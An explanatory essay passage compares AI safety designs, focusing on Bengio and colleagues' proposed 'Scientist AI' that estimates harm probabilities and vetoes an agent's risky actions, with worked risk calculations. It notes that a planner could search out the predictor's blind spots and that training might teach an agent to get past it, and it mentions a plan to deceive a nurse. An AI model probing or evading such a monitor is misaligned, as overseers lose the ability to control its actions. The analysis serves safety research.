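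LeCun's design is a better starting point because its intrinsic cost already scores states the agent has only imagined. If the agent imagines a patient in pain, the cost rises before anyone is hurt. But the cost applies to the predicted state and not to the agent's purpose, so a plan to deceive a nurse scores as acceptable if the nurse ends up content. Silver and Sutton's reward network would need the agent's internal states as an additional input.

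### A predictor with a veto

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes using a separate system to check an agent's actions rather than changing the agent's motives. This "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals in the world. Developers would train it to give accurate probabilities, without rewarding it for anything that happens as a result of its answers. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

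The Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an agent that people don't trust. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. It would consider many possible explanations of what it sees and weight each by how well it fits the evidence:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | action, theory)

In the earlier example, a robot mistakes a man in the corridor for furniture. If the predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability to furniture and 10 per cent to a man, who would step back into the robot 5 per cent of the time, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent. This exceeds a limit of 0.1 per cent, so the predictor blocks the robot from passing close. A planner that acts only on the most likely explanation predicts no harm.

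LeCun's planner could also allow for this uncertainty by using its latent variables to average over explanations. The more important difference is that the Scientist AI is separate from the planner. LeCun's guardrail costs use the same perception and world model as the planner, so one mistake can make both wrong. A predictor trained separately might make different mistakes. The predictor also sets a hard limit, which an urgent delivery can't outweigh. The latent safety filter that stopped a robot spilling Skittles works similarly, but it had to learn one kind of accident from labelled examples, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that can recognize harm in general.

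The Scientist AI would learn what people regard as harm largely from what they have written. This would bring human data back into the system, as the language-model judge does, but here as evidence. The Scientist AI is supposed to treat a sentence as something that somebody wrote, which may be false, and to infer why they wrote it, and it does not need to behave like the writer to do this.

Setting the limit would be difficult because an agent takes so many actions. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a true 0.1 per cent risk of harm, independent of the others. The chance that it harms somebody within a day is

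1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A limit of one in ten million would reduce this to about 4 per cent a year. But then the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand, and engineers would need an enormous number of trials to check that it could.

A planner can also find the predictor's mistakes by searching, as it can with LeCun's guardrails. Engineers could allow the planner only a few attempts before a person has to step in, but many tasks would then go unfinished. With Silver and Sutton's agents, engineers would also have to make sure training didn't reward actions for getting past the predictor. Otherwise the agent would gradually learn what the predictor misses, as the loan model learned to use tone.

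The veto would probably reduce capability less than MONA would, because a good predictor might be able to assess a strategy that no human overseer could follow. It would still block some excellent plans. When an action is so new that plausible theories predict different results, even a small weight on a theory that predicts harm can push the estimate over the limit. This would typically happen with a drug that works by an unknown mechanism. People could relax the limit for experiments in a sealed laboratory, where mistakes do less harm, but experiments on patients would remain slow.

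The veto could be added to either programme's agents without redesigning them, which makes it the easiest of these repairs to combine with the others. Its main weakness is a lack of evidence, because Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no results from a working Scientist AI. Somebody would also have to define harm for their predictor, as for LeCun's guardrails.
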